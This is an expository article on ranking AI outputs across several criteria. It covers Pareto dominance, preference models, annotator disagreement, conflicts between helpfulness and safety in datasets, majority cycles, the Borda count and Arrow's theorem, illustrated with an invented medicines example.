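# Multi-criteria and Pareto ranking of AI outputs

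## What does it mean to rank AI outputs on several criteria?

Multi-criteria ranking compares the outputs of an AI system without first reducing the quality of each output to one number. A reviewer judges each output separately on several criteria, such as safety and accuracy, and compares the outputs on each one. Pareto ranking, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), is the most cautious version. It places output A above output B only if A is at least as good as B on every criterion and better on at least one. If neither output meets this condition against the other, the pair stays unranked.

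Usual practice is different. A person, or a second AI model acting as judge, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many such picks and fit one score to each response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard way of doing this, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ has a hidden score $r(y)$, and that the chance of a judge picking $y$ over $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

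$$P(y \text{ over } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked over the other. A lead of one unit raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two units raises it to about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. Developers then train a language model to produce responses with high scores.

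*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula, including that a single number determines preferences, so that there are no "multi-dimensional preferences". The book adds that real data often violate the assumptions. Two responses can get nearly the same score because they are alike, or because each is much better than the other on a different criterion, and nobody can tell which from the scores.

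### Five responses to one question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot produces five responses, and a reviewer scores each out of 10 on safety, accuracy and usefulness. The example and its numbers are invented.

| Response | Safety | Accuracy | Usefulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| R2 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| R3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
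| R4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| R5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

R1 might advise the user to consult a pharmacist before taking anything but misdescribe how the medicines interact. R3 might give a clear, mostly correct dosing schedule but omit a serious warning.

A *criterion* is one respect in which a reviewer judges an output, and the criteria here are safety, accuracy and usefulness. An output's *score vector* lists its score on each criterion, so R1's is (9, 3, 6). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry, some philosophers similarly hold that "A is better than B" makes no sense until the speaker has specified the consideration on which A and B are being compared.

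A *total order* ranks one output above the other in every pair. Adding up the scores comes close to producing one. R1, R2 and R3 tie at 18, R4 comes next and R5 comes last, so the result is a total order with ties. The tie between R1 and R3 should worry anyone who reviews medical advice, because their safety scores are 6 points apart.

*Pareto dominance* does without the addition. With $a_k$ for the score of output A on criterion $k$, and $b_k$ for the score of output B:

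$$A \text{ dominates } B \iff a_k \ge b_k \text{ for every } k, \text{ and } a_k > b_k \text{ for at least one } k$$

R2 dominates R5 because it is safer (6 against 5), more accurate (9 against 4) and equally useful. R4 also dominates R5, with equal safety and higher scores on the other two criteria. These are the only cases of dominance in the table. R1 does not dominate R5, even though its total score is higher (18 against 12), because R5 is one point more accurate.

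The *Pareto front* is the set of outputs that no other available output dominates, here R1, R2, R3 and R4. R4 belongs on the front even though its total is three points below the other three. R1, R2 and R3 each score 3 on some criterion, while R4 scores at least 5 on all of them, so none of the three matches R4 on every criterion.

Dominance ranks two of the ten pairs among the five responses. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked but is consistent: the comparisons never run in a circle, and if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. Dominance uses only the order of the scores on each criterion, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide how many points of accuracy make up for a point of safety. It does assume that the reviewer has correctly identified whether higher or lower scores are better on each criterion, and that a gain on one criterion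 with no loss on the others never makes an output worse.

### Ties and incomparable pairs

Two outputs are *incomparable* when each is better than the other on some criterion. R1 and R3 are incomparable because R1 is safer, while R3 is more accurate and more useful. A *tie* is a finding that two outputs are equal. In everyday speech, people say "neither is better" for both, which causes a lot of confusion.

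A small improvement to one of the outputs shows the difference. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and Raz thought it would not be. Ruth Chang later named this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument. The same argument applies to the medicines question. Raising R1's accuracy from 3 to 4 gives (9, 4, 6), a response that is better than R1. It now also has a higher total than R3, 19 to 18, so a single point of accuracy has settled a choice in which six points of safety stood against three of accuracy and three of usefulness. Under dominance, the improved response and R3 are still incomparable.

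Reading incomparable pairs as ties does a second kind of damage, which Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, show with three computer programs and three tests. The first program passes tests one and two, the second passes only test three, and the third passes only test one. The first dominates the third, and the second is incomparable with both. Now score the incomparable pairs as ties. The first program equals the second, the second equals the third, and so the first must equal the third, which erases an improvement that the tests had established. The same thing happens among the five responses. R1 is incomparable with R2 and also with R5, and if both pairs were ties, R2 would equal R5, which it dominates. Equality passes along a chain and incomparability does not. (Two programs with identical test results also stay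 unordered in the method of Yamashita and colleagues, though these are equal on every test and "tie" is the right word for them.)

Not everybody accepts the Small Improvement Argument. Some philosophers reply that one career is better but we don't know enough to tell which. Others say that "at least as good as" is vague, as "bald" is, and that in borderline cases it is indeterminate which career is better. Chang herself concludes that the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. This dispute is about value all things considered, and Pareto ranking doesn't require settling it. R1 and R3 are incomparable on the basis of their score vectors alone, even if a pharmacist firmly believes that R1 is the better response. The pharmacist is also considering how much safety matters relative to the other criteria, which the score vectors don't include.

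### Responses, models and policies

So far, the ranked items have been individual responses to a single prompt. The same definitions apply to whole models and to policies, but a conclusion about one kind of item may not hold for another.

The best-known rankings of whole models come from arenas, websites where a user submits a prompt, sees two responses without knowing which models wrote them, and picks one. The usual leaderboard fits one score per model. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) instead gives each model a score on each objective and looks for the Pareto front. With coding, mathematics and instruction-following as the objectives, this method put three models on the front in an arena dataset with comparisons up to July 2025.

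Shan and colleagues define the front a little differently from the standard definition. For them, a model leaves the front only if some other model is better on *every* objective. They reason that when two models tie on an objective, a user who cares only about that objective has no reason to discard either. Ties also make their statistical guarantees harder to secure. Under their rule, R5 in the medicines question would return to the front, because R2 only ties with it on usefulness and R4 only ties with it on safety. All five responses would then be on the front. Anyone who reads that an output is "Pareto-optimal" should therefore check which definition is in use.

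In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt. One model can support many policies. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) compares decoding strategies, the procedures that turn a language model's word probabilities into text. It uses a dominance relation to order these strategies on several quality metrics at once.

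A policy can have an average score vector that no single response has. For example, a policy that gives R1, R2 and R3 with equal probability averages (6, 6, 6). That beats R4 on every criterion, although none of the three responses dominates R4. This doesn't necessarily make it the better policy, because each user gets a single response that scores 3 on one criterion, and for a third of users that criterion is safety.

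Halpern and colleagues point out that a scoring function can have good properties as a ranking of responses, yet training on it may produce a policy without those properties. When training strongly favours high scores, even a small difference between two responses' scores can shift a large share of the probability from one to the other. An error that looked minor in the ranking may then be quite visible in what the model writes.

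### Disagreement between criteria and between people

A single reviewer who scores R1 and R3 finds R1 safer but R3 more accurate and useful. This is a disagreement between criteria, and hiring more reviewers will not remove it. Disagreement between people occurs when two reviewers read the same pair and pick different winners. Halpern and colleagues describe standard training methods as treating annotators (the people who pick the winners) as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

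This supposed noise is common. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison, and the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Many datasets can't be used to measure this kind of disagreement. In PRISM, another collection of human preferences, only one participant rates each conversation.

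A figure like 50.1% can have different causes. Two experts may disagree about whether a response is accurate, or they may agree on every score but differ on which criteria matter most. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) discusses the second case as "commensuration bias", in which evaluators turn the same criterion scores into different overall verdicts. Suppose two reviewers both accept the scores (9, 3, 6) for R1 and (3, 6, 9) for R3. One cares most about safety and picks R1, while the other cares most about usefulness and picks R3. If reviewers are split evenly between these two priorities, the Bradley-Terry model gives R1 and R3 equal scores, as it would if every reviewer tossed a coin.

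*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found disagreement both between readers and between criteria. Seven students read 60 pairs of short stories, each pair with one story from a model trained for step-by-step reasoning and one from a model without that training. For each pair they chose a winner on five criteria, including empathy and engagement, and then an overall winner, with no ties allowed. Agreement between the students was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070 (0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 36.7% of pairs, and another did in 80%. Results also varied by criterion. When two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were compared, the reasoning model won 61.4% of the judgements on provoking emotion but only 39.3% of those on engagement, though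 with so few readers the engagement figure is statistically compatible with an even split.

According to the study, readers probably disagreed because they gave the criteria different weights. This is plausible but unproven, and taste in fiction surely varies more than opinion on drug interactions. In the same experiment, the AI judge preferred the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs, while readers gave that model 55.2% of their votes. Relying on an AI judge can therefore hide disagreement among readers.

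Averaging over people can hide as much as adding up criteria. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still reproduces the overall figure of 50%. Wu and Bodhwani survey research that treats human disagreement as part of what a model should represent, and they argue that what the model should do with the disagreement and whose preferences count must be asked separately. Choosing the criteria doesn't settle either question, so a careful evaluator keeps one entry for each reviewer, criterion and output, and leaves any averaging until later.

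### Where the tools come from

Under Pareto's original test in economics, one state of a society is an improvement on another if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. Replacing the people with criteria gives the definition of dominance above.

Social choice theory, the study of how groups can make collective decisions from their members' preferences, allows a similar substitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century, and its modern growth to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black in the 20th. Arrow asked which procedures can derive one collective ordering from many individual ones. His answer was an impossibility theorem, which the encyclopedia's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) entry calls "startling". Most applications to AI still combine the preferences of people.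 *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper, argues that the theory should guide which humans give input, what kind of feedback they give, and how developers combine it.

The same mathematics works if each criterion's ranking is treated as a ballot. R1 comes first and R3 last on safety, while R2 comes first and R1 last on accuracy. The analogy is limited because criteria have no claim to an equal say, as voters usually do, so it isn't unfair to give safety more weight than usefulness.

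Multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research that took its modern form in the early 1960s, starts from a single decision-maker with conflicting aims, such as a car buyer who wants comfort, safety and a low price. Its practitioners look for the options that no other option dominates, but often too many remain to be much help. To narrow them down further, they have to ask the buyer for information that the scores don't contain, such as how much more the buyer would pay for a safer car.

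## What does a single overall preference leave out?

When a reviewer picks R3 over R1, the record shows only that R3 won. A later reader can't tell that R1 was six points safer, or whether the reviewer noticed. How much this matters depends on how often the criteria conflict. If the safer of two responses were nearly always also the more accurate and useful one, an overall pick would lose very little information. Several datasets make it possible to count how often the criteria conflict.

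### How often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked two responses to the same prompt by harmlessness and, independently, by helpfulness. In one example, the prompt is "How to become a serial killer". The response that refuses and mentions the legal risks wins on harmlessness, while the other wins on helpfulness because it follows the instruction more fully and is better structured. The pair is incomparable, and a worker who had to give one overall preference would first have to decide how much each criterion counts.

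In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected such labels on a larger scale. Their dataset has 44,600 prompts, most of which language models generated to cover particular kinds of harm, and 166,800 preference records. Some records hold separate picks for helpfulness and harmlessness, while others hold a single pick for which the annotator weighed the two against each other.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favoured different responses in 53.83% of pairs. They call their dataset BeaverTails, the name of a sibling project, but the 10,000-pair subset they link to is PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. The figure is therefore a single measurement, even if it appears under both names.

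A comparison with chance helps to interpret it. Suppose annotators chose the winner on each criterion by tossing a separate coin. Two coins disagree half the time. With $k$ criteria, the probability that at least two of the coins disagree is

$$1 - 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

Li and colleagues also counted conflicts in HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators scored general-purpose responses on up to five criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last column below gives the coin-toss figure.

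| Dataset | Criteria | Pairs in conflict | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | 2 | 53.83% | 50% |
| HelpSteer | 3 | 11.86% | 75% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.89% | 87.5% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.94% | 93.75% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, knowing which response is more helpful is almost no help in predicting which is safer, and the more helpful response is slightly more likely to be the less safe one. In HelpSteer, the criteria mostly agree. Some of that agreement may come from ties, since two criteria can't conflict when the responses score the same on one of them, but ties are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points between the datasets. How much a single preference leaves out therefore depends heavily on which criteria it replaces and on what users ask.

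Reward models, which developers train to predict human picks, can disagree more sharply than the human labels do. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model put two responses in the same order for only 26.0% of pairs on prompts from HH-RLHF, another collection of human preferences, and 26.1% on prompts from BeaverTails. Chance agreement would be 50%. The responses came from a model that had not been optimised for either criterion. Humour and helpfulness also clashed, with agreement of 35.6% and 38.3%. These figures are based on reward models' scores, and a reward model may exaggerate a tendency in its training data, for example by treating any refusal as unhelpful.

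Part of the conflict between helpfulness and safety comes from how they are defined. The annotation instructions in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers images as well as text, exclude ethics and safety from the helpfulness score and require a score of 0 for a refusal without explanation. Under these rules, a bare refusal must score lower on helpfulness than a detailed answer, however dangerous the request. This exclusion is reasonable because a helpfulness score that included safety would overlap with the separate safety score. But it means that a conflict share of 54% partly reflects the scoring rules as well as the responses.

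Some conflicts also carry little information. If both responses are short refusals, an annotator who has to pick a winner on each criterion may pick different winners for no good reason, and the pair still counts as a conflict. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) distinguish informative conflicts from the rest in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* and report that discarding every conflicting pair removes useful training data.

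Separate picks for each criterion also leave something out, because the more harmless of two responses may still be harmful. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a filter built on the model GPT-4o-mini classed the chosen response as unsafe in 82.2% of 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. The filter may be stricter than the original annotators, but they had only marked which of two responses was safer. In the medicines question, R2 beats R3 on safety by 6 to 3, but a hospital would still need to know whether 6 is safe enough. Ji and colleagues also record a separate safety label for every response, so this information is lost only if a developer uses the picks alone.

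### What overall verdicts reward

Separate labels show when criteria conflict. To learn which criterion has more influence on the overall verdict, researchers have to compare overall verdicts with scores on each criterion. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early attempt to do this. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten types of error, including factual errors, repetition and unjustified refusal. A different group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating.

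Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's own text lowered it much less, which suggests that an overall rating is a poor measure of accuracy. Little can be concluded about safety, because harmful content appeared in fewer than 1% of the outputs, too few to estimate its effect. The models date from 2023, and the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

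In a much larger study, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (*Preferred, Not Safer*, 2026) analysed judgements from a platform where clinicians compare answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote them. The clinicians picked the better answer and scored both on several criteria from −2 to +2. For 5,168 comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues could check each pick against the same clinician's scores.

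| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was no safer in 46.0% of cases, the sum of the last two columns in the harmlessness row. Their title is stronger than this evidence justifies, because clinicians rarely chose an answer they rated as less safe, and many of the equal scores presumably belong to pairs in which both answers were acceptable. The table does show that an overall choice can't replace a safety score. A reader who sees only the winner doesn't know whether the clinician found it safer, equally safe or, in one case in 25, less safe. In 19.8% of comparisons, the winner had no advantage on any of the safety-related criteria, which also included clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty.

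Elhassan and colleagues next tried to predict the picks from different groups of features. They measured success with a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 for predictions no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect ones. Accuracy and harmlessness scores together reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the study calls surface features, reached 0.588. Whether an answer refused or referred the patient elsewhere had almost no predictive power.

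The label "surface" is questionable for a group of features that includes completeness, since an answer about drug interactions that omits a warning is both incomplete and unsafe. The safety scores and the surface features also overlap a great deal. All the features together reached only 0.731, far below the sum of the separate figures, so most of what the safety scores explain could equally be attributed to clarity, completeness and length. The data can't show which of these the clinicians were responding to.

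GPT-OSS 120B was the most preferred model, but it received failing harmlessness scores in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred. Different models answered different cases, and models that could read images got difficult cases more often, so the gap may partly reflect which cases each model answered.

### Can raters keep the criteria apart?

All of these comparisons depend on accuracy scores actually measuring accuracy. The *halo effect* is the tendency for one strong impression to influence every judgement about the same thing. A rater who finds a response well written may score it higher on accuracy without checking its claims. Halo effects make criteria look more alike than they are, and can make one response appear to dominate another when the two are incomparable.

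Hosking and colleagues found evidence of this by sometimes showing raters an output that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such an output deserves a low score for relevance, but it should contain about as many factual errors and self-contradictions as any other. Raters still reported more of both. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general opinion first and then look for errors that fit it.

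In their second experiment, the three researchers used hidden instructions to tell models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the response sounded confident. Across the outputs, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complex language. We can't tell from correlation alone whether sounding confident raises ratings or good answers tend to sound confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, but it relies on their judgement, and they weren't neutral about the result.

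The clinicians' scores raise the same problem. Elhassan and colleagues found that answers with failing marks for accuracy or harmlessness also scored worse on all the other criteria. These answers may be bad in many ways, since a model that misreads a case will reason poorly about it and give dangerous advice. But the same clinician gave all the scores and the overall pick, so a halo effect could produce the same pattern. A halo effect would also make the picks contradict the safety scores less often than they should, in which case 4.0% is an underestimate. Having a different rater score each criterion would help distinguish the two explanations.

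Asking separate questions seems to make raters more consistent. Dai and colleagues report agreement of 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when workers gave one overall preference. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so the improvement is larger than it looks. It would make sense if raters sometimes disagree about the overall winner because they weigh the criteria differently, since separate questions don't require them to weigh the criteria. Still, agreement below 70% is poor evidence about any particular pair.

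Some criteria are easier to judge than others. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Refusals are easy to see, while checking a fact takes work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in agreement between expert annotators and an AI judge, LLaMA-3.1-70B. Both marked responses as better than, worse than or equivalent to a reference answer. They agreed on 98.4% of the judgements on safety, 84.8% on proactivity (whether a refusal also offers a constructive alternative), 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness. The paper's overall figure of 81.0% is the average of the four and describes none of them well. The responses came from versions of the old LLaMA-7B, whose failures may be easier to spot than those of a current model.

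High agreement on safety can mislead when harmful responses are rare. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an AI judge labelled 1,050 exchanges as harmful or harmless, and all three gave the same label to 948 of them, or 90.29%. Most were harmless, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 at chance to 1 at full agreement, was 0.72. One person marked 103 exchanges as harmful, while the other marked 161 and the judge 163.

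These counts imply that all three raters agreed on at most 103 harmful exchanges and that at least one rater marked each of the 102 disputed exchanges as harmful. So they agreed on at most about half of the exchanges that any of them considered harmful. The agreement rate does not show this proportion, which is more useful to a safety reviewer.

AI judges may agree with people without scoring each criterion separately. A judge could match the human safety labels closely and still give fluent writing higher factuality scores, particularly if people do the same. To test this, researchers would need to run experiments on the judges similar to those that used misplaced outputs and altered tone.

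### When one ordering loses little

A single overall preference may leave out little that matters in practice. If output A beats output B on every criterion, any sensible way of combining the scores also puts A first, and the overall preference loses only the size of the differences. It can lose information about the order only when the criteria disagree about which output is better. In HelpSteer, fewer than one in five pairs conflict in this way, even with all five criteria, so a developer who wants a better general-purpose assistant could reasonably decide that separate labels aren't worth collecting.

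Evidence about whole models supports the same conclusion. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Each model ran under two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, giving 16 configurations. Models that did better on one benchmark usually did better on others.

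Shi and colleagues measured this with principal component analysis. Take a table with a row for each configuration and a column $x_j$ for each benchmark. The first *principal component* is the weighted total of the columns that differs most from row to row, with weights $w_j$ whose squares add up to 1. Its share of the variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{54} x_{54})}{\text{Var}(x_1) + \text{Var}(x_2) + \dots + \text{Var}(x_{54})}$$

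If all the benchmarks rose and fell in exact proportion, the first principal component would capture 100% of the variation, and one number per configuration would reproduce the whole table. R1, R2 and R3 all have a total score of 18, so the total captures none of the variation between them. The most that any weighting can capture is 50%. One weighting that does so is safety minus usefulness, which isn't a sensible measure of quality. A principal component describes where items differ, but it doesn't necessarily show which of them is better.

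For the Harbor data, the reported share of variation explained by a single factor is 67.1% when each column is a benchmark and 32.0% when each column is an individual task. In the main text of their paper, Shi and colleagues write only that a single capability factor explains most of the variation between benchmarks. The drop has at least two possible causes. Tasks may call for different skills, and averaging them into a benchmark score hides those differences. Results on one task are also noisy, since each configuration had only three attempts, and noise lowers the share even if a single ability determines performance on every task. The figures alone can't separate these causes.

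A few tasks are often enough if the goal is only to rank configurations. Three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark reproduced its ranking with an average rank correlation of about 0.92. The correlation was 0.75 for CyberGym, which tests the ability to trigger software vulnerabilities.

Sixteen configurations are a small sample for 54 columns. A table with 16 rows has at most 15 components, so the first would account for at least 6.7% of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common, and chance patterns would raise that share. The 16 configurations are also not independent, because they are eight models from three companies, each counted twice. The choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. One unusual model, strong at coding and weak at everything else, could change the result noticeably.

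Most of the benchmarks test abilities such as programming, mathematics and research, and very few test safety. StrongReject is an exception. It gives models forbidden requests, many of them disguised, and scores them highly for refusing. Shi and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that add information the others don't. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that a ranking by general capability is a poor guide to which model refuses dangerous requests.

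Variance is also a bad measure of importance. Suppose every model refuses between 95% and 99% of dangerous requests, while coding scores range from 20% to 80%. Safety would then contribute almost nothing to the first principal component, even though the least safe model complies with five times as many dangerous requests as the safest.

The Harbor models range from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and such large differences in ability make most scores rise together. R1 to R5 all come from one chatbot answering one question, so there is less reason to expect a response that is better on one criterion to be better on the others. PKU-SafeRLHF is closer to that situation because it pairs responses to the same prompt, and its two labels conflict in more than half of the pairs.

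## Why can voting among criteria fail to give one ranking?

Majority voting among criteria can pick a winner for each pair of outputs, but with three or more outputs, those results may not fit into any ranking. Each criterion counts as one vote for the output that scores higher on it, and the output with more votes wins the pair. The reviewer doesn't have to weigh safety against accuracy, and the vote picks a winner in many pairs that Pareto dominance leaves unranked.

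### A majority cycle in the medicines question

| Pair | Safety favours | Accuracy favours | Usefulness favours | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | R1 | R2 | R1 | R1 |
| R2 and R3 | R2 | R2 | R3 | R2 |
| R3 and R1 | R1 | R3 | R3 | R3 |

R1 beats R2, R2 beats R3, and R3 beats R1, each on two of the three criteria. This is a *majority cycle*, which Condorcet described in 1785. No ranking of the three responses agrees with all three results. Each criterion ranks the responses consistently, but a different pair of criteria forms the majority in each comparison.

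A reviewer who doesn't notice the cycle may still pick a winner, but the order of her comparisons decides which response it is. Suppose she compares two responses and then compares the winner with the third. If she starts with R1 and R2, R1 wins and then loses to R3. If she starts with R2 and R3, R2 wins and then loses to R1. Whichever response she leaves out of the first comparison wins overall.

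Giving safety extra votes doesn't help much. As long as no criterion has half of the votes, any two criteria outvote the third and the cycle remains. If one criterion has more than half, it decides every pair in which its scores differ, and the other criteria only break ties.

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle either, because R1's hidden score would have to be higher than R2's, R2's higher than R3's, and R3's higher than R1's. If a judge always picks the response that wins on more criteria, the model's best fit is three equal scores. It then gives each response a 50% chance of winning every comparison, although the judge's picks are completely predictable.

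The mathematician Kenneth May found that some students chose in a circle, as they would if they counted criteria. He asked them to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and like R1, R2 and R3, each was best on one criterion, second on another and worst on the third. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that utility theory, which represents preferences on a single scale, can't describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations.

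Later evidence gives less support to May's conclusion. Someone who tossed a coin for each of three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so one round of choices can't distinguish a cyclic preference from indecision. *Transitive Mate Preferences* therefore used repeated choices between potential romantic partners. It compared four models of consistent preference with four that allow cycles, and all four consistent models described the choices better. Cycles may therefore be uncommon in human judgement, though they remain a risk for a procedure that counts criteria.

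### The Borda count

Borda's method avoids cycles by ranking outputs by their total points. On each criterion, an output earns one point for each output it beats and half a point for each one it ties.

| Response | Points without R5 | Points with R5 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5 | 7 |
| R2 | 5 | 7.5 |
| R3 | 5 | 7 |
| R4 | 3 | 5.5 |
| R5 | | 3 |

Without R5, the three responses in the cycle tie. Adding R5 makes R2 the winner, because R2 earns 2.5 points against R5, from two wins and a tie, while R1 and R3 each earn 2 points, from wins on two criteria and a loss on one. R5 changes the result even though R2 dominates it and no one would choose R5 when R2 is available.

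Anyone who controls the list can exploit this. For example, they could replace R5 with a poor imitation of R3 that scores (2, 5, 8). R3 beats the imitation on all three criteria, R2 beats it on two and R1 on one, so the totals become 8 for R3, 7 for R2 and 6 for R1.

*The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (Zwicker, 1991) uses a method from electrical circuit analysis to split the net votes between candidates into a cyclic part and a remainder. The cyclic part cancels out of the Borda totals, because each candidate wins as much from one neighbour as it loses to the other. In the original tie, the net votes among R1, R2 and R3 are entirely cyclic, so the Borda count can't separate them unless there is a fourth response that they beat by different margins.

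Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, measured how often adding systems to real leaderboards changes the order of those already there. They treated tasks as voters and applied eight voting rules to older language benchmarks, including GLUE (30 systems) and its successor SuperGLUE (22 systems). They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of the original two changed. Under the Borda count, it changed an average of 7.96 times for GLUE and 5.38 times for SuperGLUE. Under the Copeland rule, which ranks a system by its majority wins minus its majority losses, the averages were 2.76 and 0.90. Ranking by average score never changes the order, because adding a system doesn't affect the other systems' averages.

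The GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards list human performance alongside the AI systems. When Rofin and colleagues replaced the average with a voting rule, human performance rose by up to 13 places on GLUE. On SuperGLUE, no system beat all the others when every task had an equal vote. Ten of the 22 systems would be unbeaten under some choice of task weights, but the weights can be extreme. T5 would be unbeaten only if two tasks each had half the weight and the rest had none.

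### Arrow's theorem for criteria

Arrow's theorem shows that these failures aren't limited to majority voting or the Borda count. With at least three outputs and at least two criteria, no rule for turning the criteria's rankings into one overall ranking can meet all five conditions below.

| Condition | Requirement | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority voting, used only where it gives a consistent ranking |
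| Social ordering | The overall ranking covers every pair, with ties allowed, and is consistent | Majority voting |
| Weak Pareto | If every criterion puts A above B, so does the overall ranking | Alphabetical order |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of A and B depends only on how each criterion orders A and B | Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion gets its way in every pair on which it has a preference | Ranking by safety alone |

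Each rule in the last column meets the other four conditions, so dropping any one of the five removes the impossibility. Weak Pareto requires very little. It doesn't determine the order of any pair among the five responses, because both cases of dominance include a tie on at least one criterion.

A group of criteria is *decisive* if the overall ranking puts A above B whenever every criterion in the group does, regardless of the other criteria. Weak Pareto makes all the criteria together decisive. The proof that the conditions clash shows that any decisive group of two or more criteria contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive criterion, which is a dictator.

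The cycle in the medicines question shows how a decisive group shrinks. Suppose that safety and accuracy together are decisive. Both put R2 above R3, so the overall ranking does too. If R1 is above R2 or level with it, then R1 is also above R3, although only safety favours R1 over R3. If R1 is below R2, then R2 is above R1, although only accuracy favours R2 over R1. Either way, the ranking follows one criterion against the other two.

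If safety overrides the other criteria on one pair, it also does so on other pairs. Suppose the rule ranks R1 above R3 because safety favours R1, although the other two criteria favour R3. Now add a response X that scores below R3 on every criterion. The rule must rank R3 above X by weak Pareto, and therefore R1 above X by consistency. Safety favours R1 over X, but accuracy and usefulness could order R1 and X either way, since both score below R3 on those criteria. By independence, the ranking of R1 and X cannot depend on R3, so safety overrides the other criteria on that pair too. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. The proof needs universal domain because it relies on imagined scores like those of X.

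### Which conditions suit criteria?

Arrow's conditions were meant for elections among people, and the case for each one changes when criteria replace the voters. A dictator is objectionable in an election, but criteria don't need equal influence, so a hospital might reasonably rank the five responses by safety alone. This puts R1 first, then R2, then R4 and R5 tied, then R3. Still, a reviewer who lists accuracy as a criterion presumably wants it to matter. Ranking by safety alone would let an advantage of a tenth of a point in safety outweigh any difference in accuracy, and R1 scores only 3 for accuracy.

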